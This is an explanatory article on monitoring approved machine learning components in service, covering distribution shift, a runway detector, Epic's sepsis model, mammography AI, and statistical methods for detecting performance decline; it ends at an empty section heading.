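# Monitoring machine learning components after approval: distribution shift, retraining and the use of service experience

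## Why does approval not settle how a learned component will perform in use?

A machine learning component is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers are putting such components into aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices, and the law generally requires evidence of safety before these products go into service. That evidence can only cover performance on data collected beforehand, and the conditions in which people use a product can differ from those its developer sampled. In-service monitoring is therefore used after approval. The manufacturer or operator collects and analyses data from a whole fleet or user base to check that the approved level of safety still holds.

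One example is a runway detector, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway in each picture that a forward-looking camera takes during descent. Other software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a real system of this type, built by the company Daedalean, in its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out what the agency expects from applicants. Daedalean's system is for small private aircraft landing on hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. Its only external sensor is the camera, and the system gives the pilot horizontal and vertical deviations from a chosen glide path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system would. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) gives a longer-term reason for developing such systems, which is that a lone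 pilot on a future airliner may not be able to do every landing task.

### From training images to approval

Development starts with images for which the correct answer, or ground truth, is already known. Here that is the true position of the runway. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the thousands or millions of numbers inside it, until its boxes closely match the true ones. Developers normally keep back two further sets of images. They use the validation set to choose settings such as the size of the network, and the test set to measure performance on images not used in training.

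The value of a test score depends heavily on how the developer divides the images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It also split the development images by runway, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked training material into the validation set. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of runway images, likewise uses about half of its airports for training and the rest for testing. A good score on airports not used in training is evidence of how the detector will perform at new airports, which is what an owner who flies to one needs.

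The developer also has to say where the component should work. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions for which engineers designed the component and for which they seek approval. Dario and colleagues wrote theirs as four conditions:

- the runway carries distinctive markings;
- the aircraft is inside the approach cone (a set of limits on distance, angle and attitude) of one runway only;
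- nothing hides any part of the runway;
- the landing takes place in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather.

Only 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set fell inside the approach cone, and the rest were discarded. The weather condition could not be checked because the image records held no weather data.

Before approval, the developer freezes the model so that its parameters stay fixed in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls this "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing while it operates. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the first version of the planned industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only frozen models that developers trained on examples with known answers. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

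The regulator receives evidence that the model will perform about as well on unseen data from its operational design domain (ODD) as it did in testing. Under EASA's definition of generalisation, this unseen data must come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. According to the same glossary, however, data collected at a different time, perhaps under different conditions, is likely to be out of distribution. Every landing after approval happens at a different time from those in the training data. The evidence therefore supports a claim about performance in use only if the data met in service follows the training distribution, and nobody can check that until the aircraft are flying.

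Even a well-designed test does not settle how a component will perform in use, because it covers only the kinds of variation its designers included. Bougacha and colleagues drew their images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. One detector, trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane, did well on X-Plane images of airports outside its training set but poorly on images from the other four sources. If the team had tested it only on X-Plane images, it would have appeared to generalise. A real camera is another source of images, and the researchers accept that simulated data alone is not enough to train and validate such systems.

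### Three ways in which use can differ from testing

Write x for an input (the image) and y for the correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of an image with an answer. Distribution shift means that

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y),

where P_train describes the data behind training and testing and P_use the data that the component meets in service. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the definition in this form for lending, where a change in the economy or in loan policy can upset a model. The formula is general, but a joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

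P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given the answer. The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, haze may become more common, or owners may begin flying to desert airports where the pavement barely stands out from the sand, but the correct box around the runway in any given image does not change. Dario and colleagues created a shift of only this kind by adding simulated fog to their test images, which left each runway's true position unchanged. The share of images with an error rose from 20.2% to 24.2% in the lightest fog, 26.1% in medium fog and 29.3% in the heaviest. Simulated sensor noise had a much larger effect, with errors in 81.6% of images at its worst. These figures cannot be used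 to predict how often an approved product would fail, because the detector was small and briefly trained, the test set included some images from outside the ODD, and the criterion was strict (one missed runway, or one box that overlapped the true one too little, made the whole image an error). The useful result is that errors became more common when fog or noise was added.

*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(x | y) unchanged. Suppose y is whether a runway is in view. The developer tested the detector on final approaches, where 90% of frames contained a runway, but owners leave it running through the whole descent, where only 10% of frames contain one. Suppose also that, in both settings, the detector finds 99% of the runways that are present and draws a false box on 1% of empty frames. About 0.1% of its boxes were false in testing,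 but 8.3% are false in use. The detector performs as well as before on each kind of frame, but a pilot who sees a box has much less reason to rely on it.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), which means that the correct answer for the same image changes. If an airport turns a runway into a taxiway, the picture from five kilometres out looks the same, but a box that used to be right is now a dangerous error. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes the pure form, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same and only their relation to the answers changes. Bougacha and colleagues did not follow anything over time, but their results illustrate how changing the correct answers affects a score. They scored one detector's 80,002 boxes twice on the same images, using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards finding runways and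 penalises false boxes. The detector scored 0.697 when only runways inside the ODD counted as correct answers, and 0.650 when runways just beyond the ODD boundary counted too.

The pure types of shift are simplifications. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that covariate shift and label shift, each assumed alone, are insufficient for common practical tasks, and it studies cases where one follows the other. A runway detector that moves from a flying school to a charter company could easily encounter different weather and a different share of frames with no runway at the same time. Sometimes the component itself causes the shift. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that using a predictor in a decision process can change the relation between inputs and outcomes, even if the inputs stay the same. For example, a doctor who acts on a patient's risk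 score may well change the patient's outcome, whereas detecting a runway does not change its position.

### How average error rises when the model stays the same

A small calculation with invented figures shows how little has to change. Let the detector err on 0.1% of images in clear weather and on 2% in haze, and let both conditions lie inside the ODD. Average error is each condition's error rate multiplied by its share of the images, then added up:

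| Share of images with haze | Calculation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% | 0.195% |
| 30% | 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% | 0.67% |

The average error rate has more than tripled because the fleet moved to hazier places or a dry season brought smoke. The model is frozen and errs as often in haze as it did before, and every image is still within the approved conditions.

Reporting error separately for each condition would help, because anyone who knows the new mix of conditions could then recalculate the overall error. EASA's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) includes both the range and the distribution of each operating parameter. If the approved ODD specifies haze on 5% of landings, a fleet that meets haze on 30% is outside it, even though each landing is individually permitted. But separate error rates are possible only for conditions that someone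 thought to list. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that fits the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the ODD included a parameter its writers overlooked. Solar panels beside a runway might be an example, if they confuse the network and the ODD has no parameter for surroundings.

### Four activities that share a vocabulary

People use "monitoring" for several different jobs, and it is easy to credit one of them with the results of another.

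| Activity | What it examines | When it acts | In the runway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitoring | Each input or output | During the flight | The system withholds its guidance because the image is abnormally dark |
| In-service monitoring | Data from the whole fleet | Over weeks or years | The manufacturer compares error rates across airports and seasons |
| Incident reporting | Events that someone noticed | After the event | A pilot reports guidance towards a taxiway |
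| Learning in use | New data, as material for changing the model | Continuously, in operation | The network's parameters change after each landing |

Runtime monitors can stop a bad output from reaching the pilot, but they also reject correct outputs. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone, one flagged images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges, and one looked for abnormal values inside the network. Together they caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all images. In the heaviest fog, the monitor of image properties caught nearly every error by rejecting about 95% of the images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this level of availability is too low for safety-critical use. A runtime monitor that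 examines one image at a time also cannot detect that hazy images have gone from 5% to 30% of the total if each of them is acceptable on its own, so detecting that change requires fleet data.

Incident reports come from the whole fleet, but they cover only the events that alarmed somebody. A box placed slightly too far left on a clear day, while the pilot is looking out of the window, will probably go unreported, even though it should count towards the error rate. The reports also leave out the number of landings that went well, so they are not enough on their own to calculate that rate.

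Learning in use changes the component under examination. The FAA observes that it is not possible to qualify every version of a system that keeps learning in operation, so assurance would have to cover the learning process, which the agency still treats as a research topic. A model can stay frozen while recorded flight data is used to train a new version on the ground, and the FAA expects each new version to go through safety assurance before release. The FAA's existing programme for the continued safety of aircraft in operation covers in-service monitoring of a frozen model, as well as changes in the environment that take the aircraft beyond the conditions first considered.

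### What monitoring can detect and what it can prove

One question about any monitoring scheme, in any industry, is what it can detect. A rise from 0.195% to 0.67% more than triples the error rate, but it adds fewer than five errors per thousand images, and counting them requires knowing the true runway position. Images without ground truth are not enough on their own. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* notes that the correct answers in new data cannot be meaningfully predicted without some assumption about the kind of shift. How far field data can get around this depends on the method and on what the aircraft records.

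A lack of reported faults in service does not prove that a component performs well. If the runway detector flies for two years and no one reports a fault, it may be very good, but it may also have flown mostly in clear weather, or pilots may have corrected its errors by eye without recording them. An applicant who offers those two years as evidence for a new approval, perhaps for airliners or for hazier regions, would have to show which of these explanations is true.

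## What changes once a system is in the field?

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

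In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

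The study covered one health system over one period, so this result does not show that the model got worse with time. Part of the gap between Michigan's figures and Epic's came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was another cause. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well in development by relying on the doctor's judgement.

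Differences between patients probably mattered too. The model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Only this explanation involves a distribution shift. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls it setting drift, as opposed to temporal drift, in which the data at one place changes over the years.

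### The pandemic and the second version

The patients monitored by Epic's sepsis model changed in early 2020, when COVID-19 reached US hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. That alone would have raised the share to only 14%, even if none of the patients who left had triggered alerts. The arrival of COVID-19 patients is the obvious explanation for the additional 410 alerts a day.

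Nurses at Michigan noticed the change first and complained of too many sepsis alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe this as a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make it concept drift. The alert counts cannot confirm this, because the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy and a ward full of very ill people can produce many correct alerts.

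Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of the original regression formula, and hospitals can fit it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, where version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently. Across the sites, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

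False alarms remained common. At a cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That cutoff was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a single default cutoff would have caught very different shares of cases at the two. The study began at each site straight after the switch to version 2, when the model had just been fitted locally, and it reports no trend over time, so it provides little evidence of how version 2's performance changes with age. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

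### Where shift comes from

Finlayson and colleagues give hospitals a checklist of causes, with separate advice for frontline clinicians and for a committee that oversees the models. The same approach extends to aircraft and cars:

| Source of shift | Gradual or sudden | Does it show in the inputs? | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor ageing, dirt, replacement parts | Ageing is gradual, replacement sudden | Usually | Maintenance staff |
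| Changes in upstream software | Sudden | Not if a value keeps its form and changes its meaning | The team that installed the update |
| New places, seasons, lighting, markings, vehicle types | Either; seasons return each year | Usually | Local users |
| Use outside the ODD | Sudden for one user, gradual across a fleet | Only if the system records the condition | The user |
| People relying on the system | Gradual | Often not | Colleagues or trainers |
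| Outputs that shape later inputs | Seconds in a vehicle, years through retraining | In a vehicle, yes; in patient records, often not | The driver or pilot; an analyst with a comparison group |
| Deliberate interference | Sudden | Not if the attacker hides it well | The user who sees a wrong output |

In aviation, it is not settled who is responsible for noticing changes once a system is in the field. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or relies on processes that developers and operators run themselves.

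A sensor can change while the scene stays the same. If the lens gets scratched or dirty, or the image chip grows noisier, the camera produces different pixels from the same runway. The correct box has not moved, so this is covariate shift. Dario and colleagues simulated such noise, but their simulation does not show how many years a real camera would take to become that noisy. Replacing the camera causes a faster shift, because the next flight uses images from a source the network may never have seen. Finlayson and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner model and technician produced each X-ray. If patients with fractures tend to go to one machine, a network can learn to recognise the machine, and it loses that clue when the scanner is replaced.

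Changes to software upstream of a model can have the same effect, even when the model and sensor stay the same. An update to a camera's exposure or sharpening would change every image in the fleet at once. In hospitals, a routine update to the records system can redefine a variable that a model uses. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes for COVID-19 worsened the performance of models trained on the older codes. Some changes leave the inputs looking normal. Newer tests for troponin, a protein that enters the blood when heart muscle is damaged, detect much smaller amounts than older tests did, so a record that reads "troponin detected" is now weaker evidence of a heart attack.

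New places and seasons are the most familiar causes of distribution shift. An aircraft owner may move to an airport with worn paint, or snow may cover the markings. New types of vehicle may also appear on the road. In medicine, an urban hospital may take over rural practices and have a different mix of patients within a month. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* contrasts gradual change, such as rising life expectancy, with sudden change, such as the fall in deaths after an effective vaccine arrives. Gradual change is harder for a local user to notice because no single week looks unusual.

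Use outside the ODD depends on what people do with the product. If a pilot lands at dusk with a daylight-only runway detector, the manufacturer will find out only if the system records the light level or the time. The second Epic model has a comparable limit, since Epic advises hospitals to disregard its scores in the first hour for any patient without a blood count. The 2026 study left out encounters that met the definition of sepsis in that period, which were between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site. Its AUROC figures therefore describe only patients inside the model's stated conditions. How many patients fall outside them depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works.

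People also adapt to a system once they start using it. Finlayson and colleagues cite a computer aid for reading mammograms that made radiologists worse at finding disease because they relied on it too much. Likewise, a pilot who has seen the detector box the runway correctly two hundred times may look out of the window less. The detector's errors then become more dangerous even though its error rate stays the same, and checking the images would not reveal the change.

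### When outputs change later inputs

A system that steers affects what its own camera sees next. Suppose the runway detector places its box slightly too far left and the pilot follows the guidance. The aircraft moves off the normal path, and the next image shows the runway from an angle that was rare in training, so the next error may well be larger. A lane-keeping system in a car has the same problem if its training data came from drivers who stayed in the middle of the lane. An attentive pilot or driver can keep the errors from building up by correcting the course.

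In medicine, the feedback loop runs through treatment and takes longer. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for transplant patients with severe lung failure, and a hospital rule denies a scarce life-support treatment to anyone below 10%. The patients die without it, and a later version of the model, retrained on those deaths, predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. In the second, a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, so the warning looks like a mistake. If 100 patients each have a 40% risk and treatment halves it, about 20 have the event instead of 40, and in a naive evaluation the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

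Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments confounding medical interventions because they alter the labels later used to judge the model. Errors in the labels can also make the model look better than it is. The 2026 Epic study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could increase its own chance of being counted as correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after version 2 was introduced. This is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals had already used version 1 alerts and the comparison might miss an effect common to both versions.

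### Deliberate interference and mixed causes

Deliberate interference differs from every other source of change because an attacker chooses inputs that make the model fail. The attacker might paint false markings, shine a light into the camera or alter the image on its way to the network. Since attackers do not choose their cases at random, a low error rate over ten thousand ordinary landings is weak evidence of how the model will perform in the next attack. EASA's concept paper covers the security of learned components in a separate part from the assurance of the learning process.

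A change in the data can have several possible causes. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of a change in inputs that could come from new measuring methods or a new kind of patient. It also warns that two datasets can look alike even though people produced them differently.

### How 128 models aged

Every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how models approach it. They took 32 datasets: the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. On each they trained four kinds of model, from a simple linear formula to a neural network, which made 128 pairs. For every pair they ran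 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year and tested it on data from dT days later. The measure of ageing was the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and truth. A value of 1 means no ageing, and a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

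The researchers report degradation in 91% of the pairs. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error stayed low, but the spread between good and bad predictions widened. Errors in the flight and clinic models rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the raw data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

The 91% does not estimate how many approved products will decline. The article reports it without a numerical threshold for degradation, and 104 of the 128 pairs concern flight delays or share prices. None of the models processed images. The deployments were replays of old records, so nobody acted on the predictions and no feedback could arise. Relative error also doesn't show how accurate a model was at the start. If the variation in an outcome stays constant, a model that explains 90% of it still explains 80% after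 its squared error doubles, but a model that starts at 70% drops to 40%.

Some models stayed accurate although their data shifted. The clinic data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers, and the Basel weather changed with the seasons, yet the errors of one model on each dataset stayed almost flat for several years. On the Basel data, the linear model remained accurate while a neural network broke down after about a year, so an alarm based only on the inputs would have given the same result for both.

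The expected error of a frozen model can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes, which can happen even when a plot of the data looks steady. Vela and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence allows when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Their comparison of the two Basel models better supports the narrower claim that the damage from a given shift depends heavily on the model.

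### Mammography models in live screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography system (version 1.2) on stored images and in live use. On 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. They found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold, the score above which the system flags an image. After such a shift, a model may still rank images in roughly the right order, but the old threshold flags too many or too few of them.

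The live phase could reveal that shift quickly because scores are available at once. Accuracy takes far longer to check because detected cancers are rare and follow-up is slow. At the earlier phase's rate of 7.5 to 9.3 detected cancers per 1,000 women, 9,266 cases would include only about 70 to 86 detected cancers. The earlier phase had used 39 months of follow-up.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a larger German study of routine use, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. The figures also measure the combined performance of radiologists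 and software, averaged over all 20 months, so a decline in the model during that time might not show.

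## How can field data show that performance has slipped?

Most manufacturers have the same problem as the researchers who ran Google's mammography system on live cases. They get inputs and outputs immediately and in large numbers, but ground truth comes later, for fewer cases, or never. Some monitoring methods therefore look for changes in the inputs, which is fast but doesn't show whether those changes cause harm. Others count errors, which measures harm but requires a lot of ground truth. Newer methods estimate errors from inputs, but rely on assumptions that cannot be fully checked with field data alone.

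### Comparing recent inputs with reference data

A two-sample test takes a set of reference inputs from before approval and a set of recent ones. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. When each image yields a single number, such as its average brightness, analysts often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F_ref(v) be the share of reference images with brightness v or less, and F_new(v) the same share of recent images. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

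Z = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|.

If 40% of the reference images but 65% of the recent ones fall below some brightness, Z is at least 0.25.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole images. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a function whose value is near 1 for two similar inputs and near 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(ref, ref′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(ref, new).

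If nothing has changed, a recent image resembles the reference images as much as the reference images resemble each other, and the terms cancel apart from sampling noise. To measure that noise, the analyst shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the original.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered in ten ways. They set each test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The best approach applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each class probability in the classifier's output, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. It detected the shift in 19% of runs with 10 new images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best version of MMD reached 61% with 1,000 images. The researchers did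 not run it on more because the computation it needs grows steeply with the size of the dataset. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov approach had the most difficulty with faint noise, which it detected in only 10% of runs even with 10,000 images.

The 5% figure applies to a single test on independent inputs. Consecutive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so 500 of them carry little more information than a few. The reference data also matter, because a test whose reference images all come from summer will probably raise an alarm every winter.

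A detected shift can also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a circle around them and tested it on photographs from the other half. The tests for shift detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The researchers even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

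In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained models on four tabular datasets with part of the data left out, then fed the missing part back in, which produced 7,273 shifts. A test with access to the true errors found a rise in average error in only 1,218 of them, though it may have missed some small rises. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners rely on input-drift metrics even though these correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance.

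The opposite failure, in which accuracy falls while the inputs look the same, is more dangerous. The runway converted into a taxiway is one example. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states more generally that no method without ground truth can detect pure concept drift if the inputs do not change with it.

After an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell recent images from reference images, then having a person label the images it most confidently identifies as recent. If the original model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. The researchers needed only a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as images. Because these are the most unusual images, the original model's error rate on them can't be taken as its error rate across the fleet.

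### Scoring one input at a time

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input its own score. Rabanser and colleagues describe, but do not test, a simple version that uses the largest class probability in the network's output as the score. A low value marks the input as unfamiliar. Other versions estimate how densely the training data covers the region around the input, or combine several networks.

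An engineer sets the threshold on reference data, for example so that the detector flags 1% of ordinary images. The threshold guarantees only this false-alarm rate, and only while new images resemble the reference data. A runtime monitor can use the score to reject an image, and in-service monitoring can track how many images are flagged. If the flagged share rises from 1% to 3% across a fleet, something has changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection for shifts that affect only a small part of the data, because their two-sample tests performed poorly when only one image in ten had changed. The number of flagged images will not rise if each hazy image looks ordinary on its own, or if the network gives a high probability to a wrong answer.

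### How many cases does it take to detect a doubled error rate?

If ground truth is available, the manufacturer can count errors directly. Suppose that a regulator approved a component at 1 error in 1,000 cases and it now makes 2. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. This one-sided version keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero and changes after every case with ground truth:

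- after an error, S rises by ln(0.002 / 0.001) = 0.693;
- after a correct answer, S falls by ln(0.999 / 0.998) = 0.0010015.

The alarm sounds when S reaches ln(1,000) = 6.91. If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, the probability that S ever gets that high is at most 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the average change per case is

0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.0010015 = 0.000387,

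and 6.91 / 0.000387 is about 18,000 cases. The final error usually carries S a little past the threshold, which adds up to 10%. In 18,000 cases the component makes about 36 errors, when 18 would be normal.

The table shows the same calculation for other rates, with the test designed each time for the rate that actually occurs. The last column assumes that the fleet makes 200 landings a day and that the ground truth is known for all of them.

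| Approved error rate | True error rate | Average cases before the alarm | Time at 200 landings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 1,700 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 18,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 64,000 | 10 to 11 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 18 million | About 245 years |

Detecting a doubling of the error rate takes about 36 errors whether the approved rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, but at the lower rate those errors take a thousand times longer to accumulate. Small rises are also slow to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a general result in which larger rises in error have a shorter expected detection delay.

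The calculation assumes that the error rate had already doubled when counting began. If the component instead performs as approved for its first 100,000 cases, S drifts down to about −31, and after the rate doubles, S needs roughly 97,000 more cases to reach the alarm threshold. The usual remedy is to reset the sum to zero whenever it goes negative. This changes the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen and the designer can control only the average number of cases between them. To guarantee an average of at least a million, the threshold must rise to ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, and detecting a doubling then takes about 36,000 cases.

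### Testing without an exact baseline

Wald's test requires exact error rates, but an approved error rate is itself an estimate from a finite test set. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence bounds instead. From the test set they calculate an upper bound U on the error rate before deployment. After each new case with ground truth, they update a lower bound L_t on the average error rate in use. The alarm sounds when

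L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the rise that the user is willing to tolerate. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/2, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The errors must lie on a bounded scale and the cases must be independent, but the distribution may keep drifting in any way.

This design ignores harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and fed it corrupted ones. Of the corruptions they tried, only sliding the digit across the image consistently raised the error rate beyond their 10% tolerance, although it would probably trouble a person least. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the heaviest fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label too often.

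This makes the method less sensitive. In the simulations, with 1,000 test cases, the uncertainty in the baseline was about 2.5 percentage points. If a component was approved with an error rate of 0.1%, a test set of that size would be useless for detecting a rise to 0.2%. The bound tightens when errors are rare, but 1,000 cases would contain about one error on average, which is too few to establish the baseline.

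The bounds must stay valid at every moment because analysts check the data repeatedly. An analyst who runs an ordinary 5% test on fresh data every month for two years has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this problem with an ordinary confidence bound designed to fail 10% of the time. Its failure rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but soon exceeded 10% when they checked it after every new observation. Splitting the 10% across all the checks restores the guarantee, but the resulting bound is looser than theirs and so less likely to detect a decline.

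### Betting against the assumption of no change

Conformal test martingales also use ground truth, but they test whether the model's errors still resemble its earlier ones. Each new case gets a strangeness score, such as the gap between the prediction and the correct answer. The score's rank among those of reference cases gives a p-value between 0 and 1, where a small value means an unusually large error. If nothing has changed, every p-value is equally likely.

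An imaginary gambler then bets that small p-values will be more common than they would be without any change. The bet 1 − (p − 0.5) multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 when the p-value is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. Raising an alarm at that point therefore keeps the false-alarm probability to at most 1%.

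*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the reference cases to match the recent mix of inputs, so a mild covariate shift no longer triggers an alarm. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, runs alongside the main one. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large for the weights to correct. If only the main one raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift.

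On three tabular datasets with a simulated concept drift, the method of Prinster and colleagues raised the alarm after 116, 190 and 173 cases on average, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Both methods limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. When the researchers compared versions that control only the average time between false alarms, the results were closer, at 102 against 111, 156 against 154, and 143 against 193, with a clear advantage on only one dataset. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theory to add a condition missing from earlier versions of the paper, that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Successive frames of a landing would break this condition, since each depends on the frame just before it.

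Podkopaev and Ramdas had already raised a more basic objection to the unweighted method. In their simulations, slow harmful and slow harmless drifts produced similar martingales, and the evidence for a shift could fade as the new conditions became normal. Weights help with some harmless shifts, but a weighted martingale still measures departure from past data rather than performance against the level set at approval. After an alarm, the manufacturer still has to work out whether the component has fallen below that level.

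### Late ground truth and small subgroups

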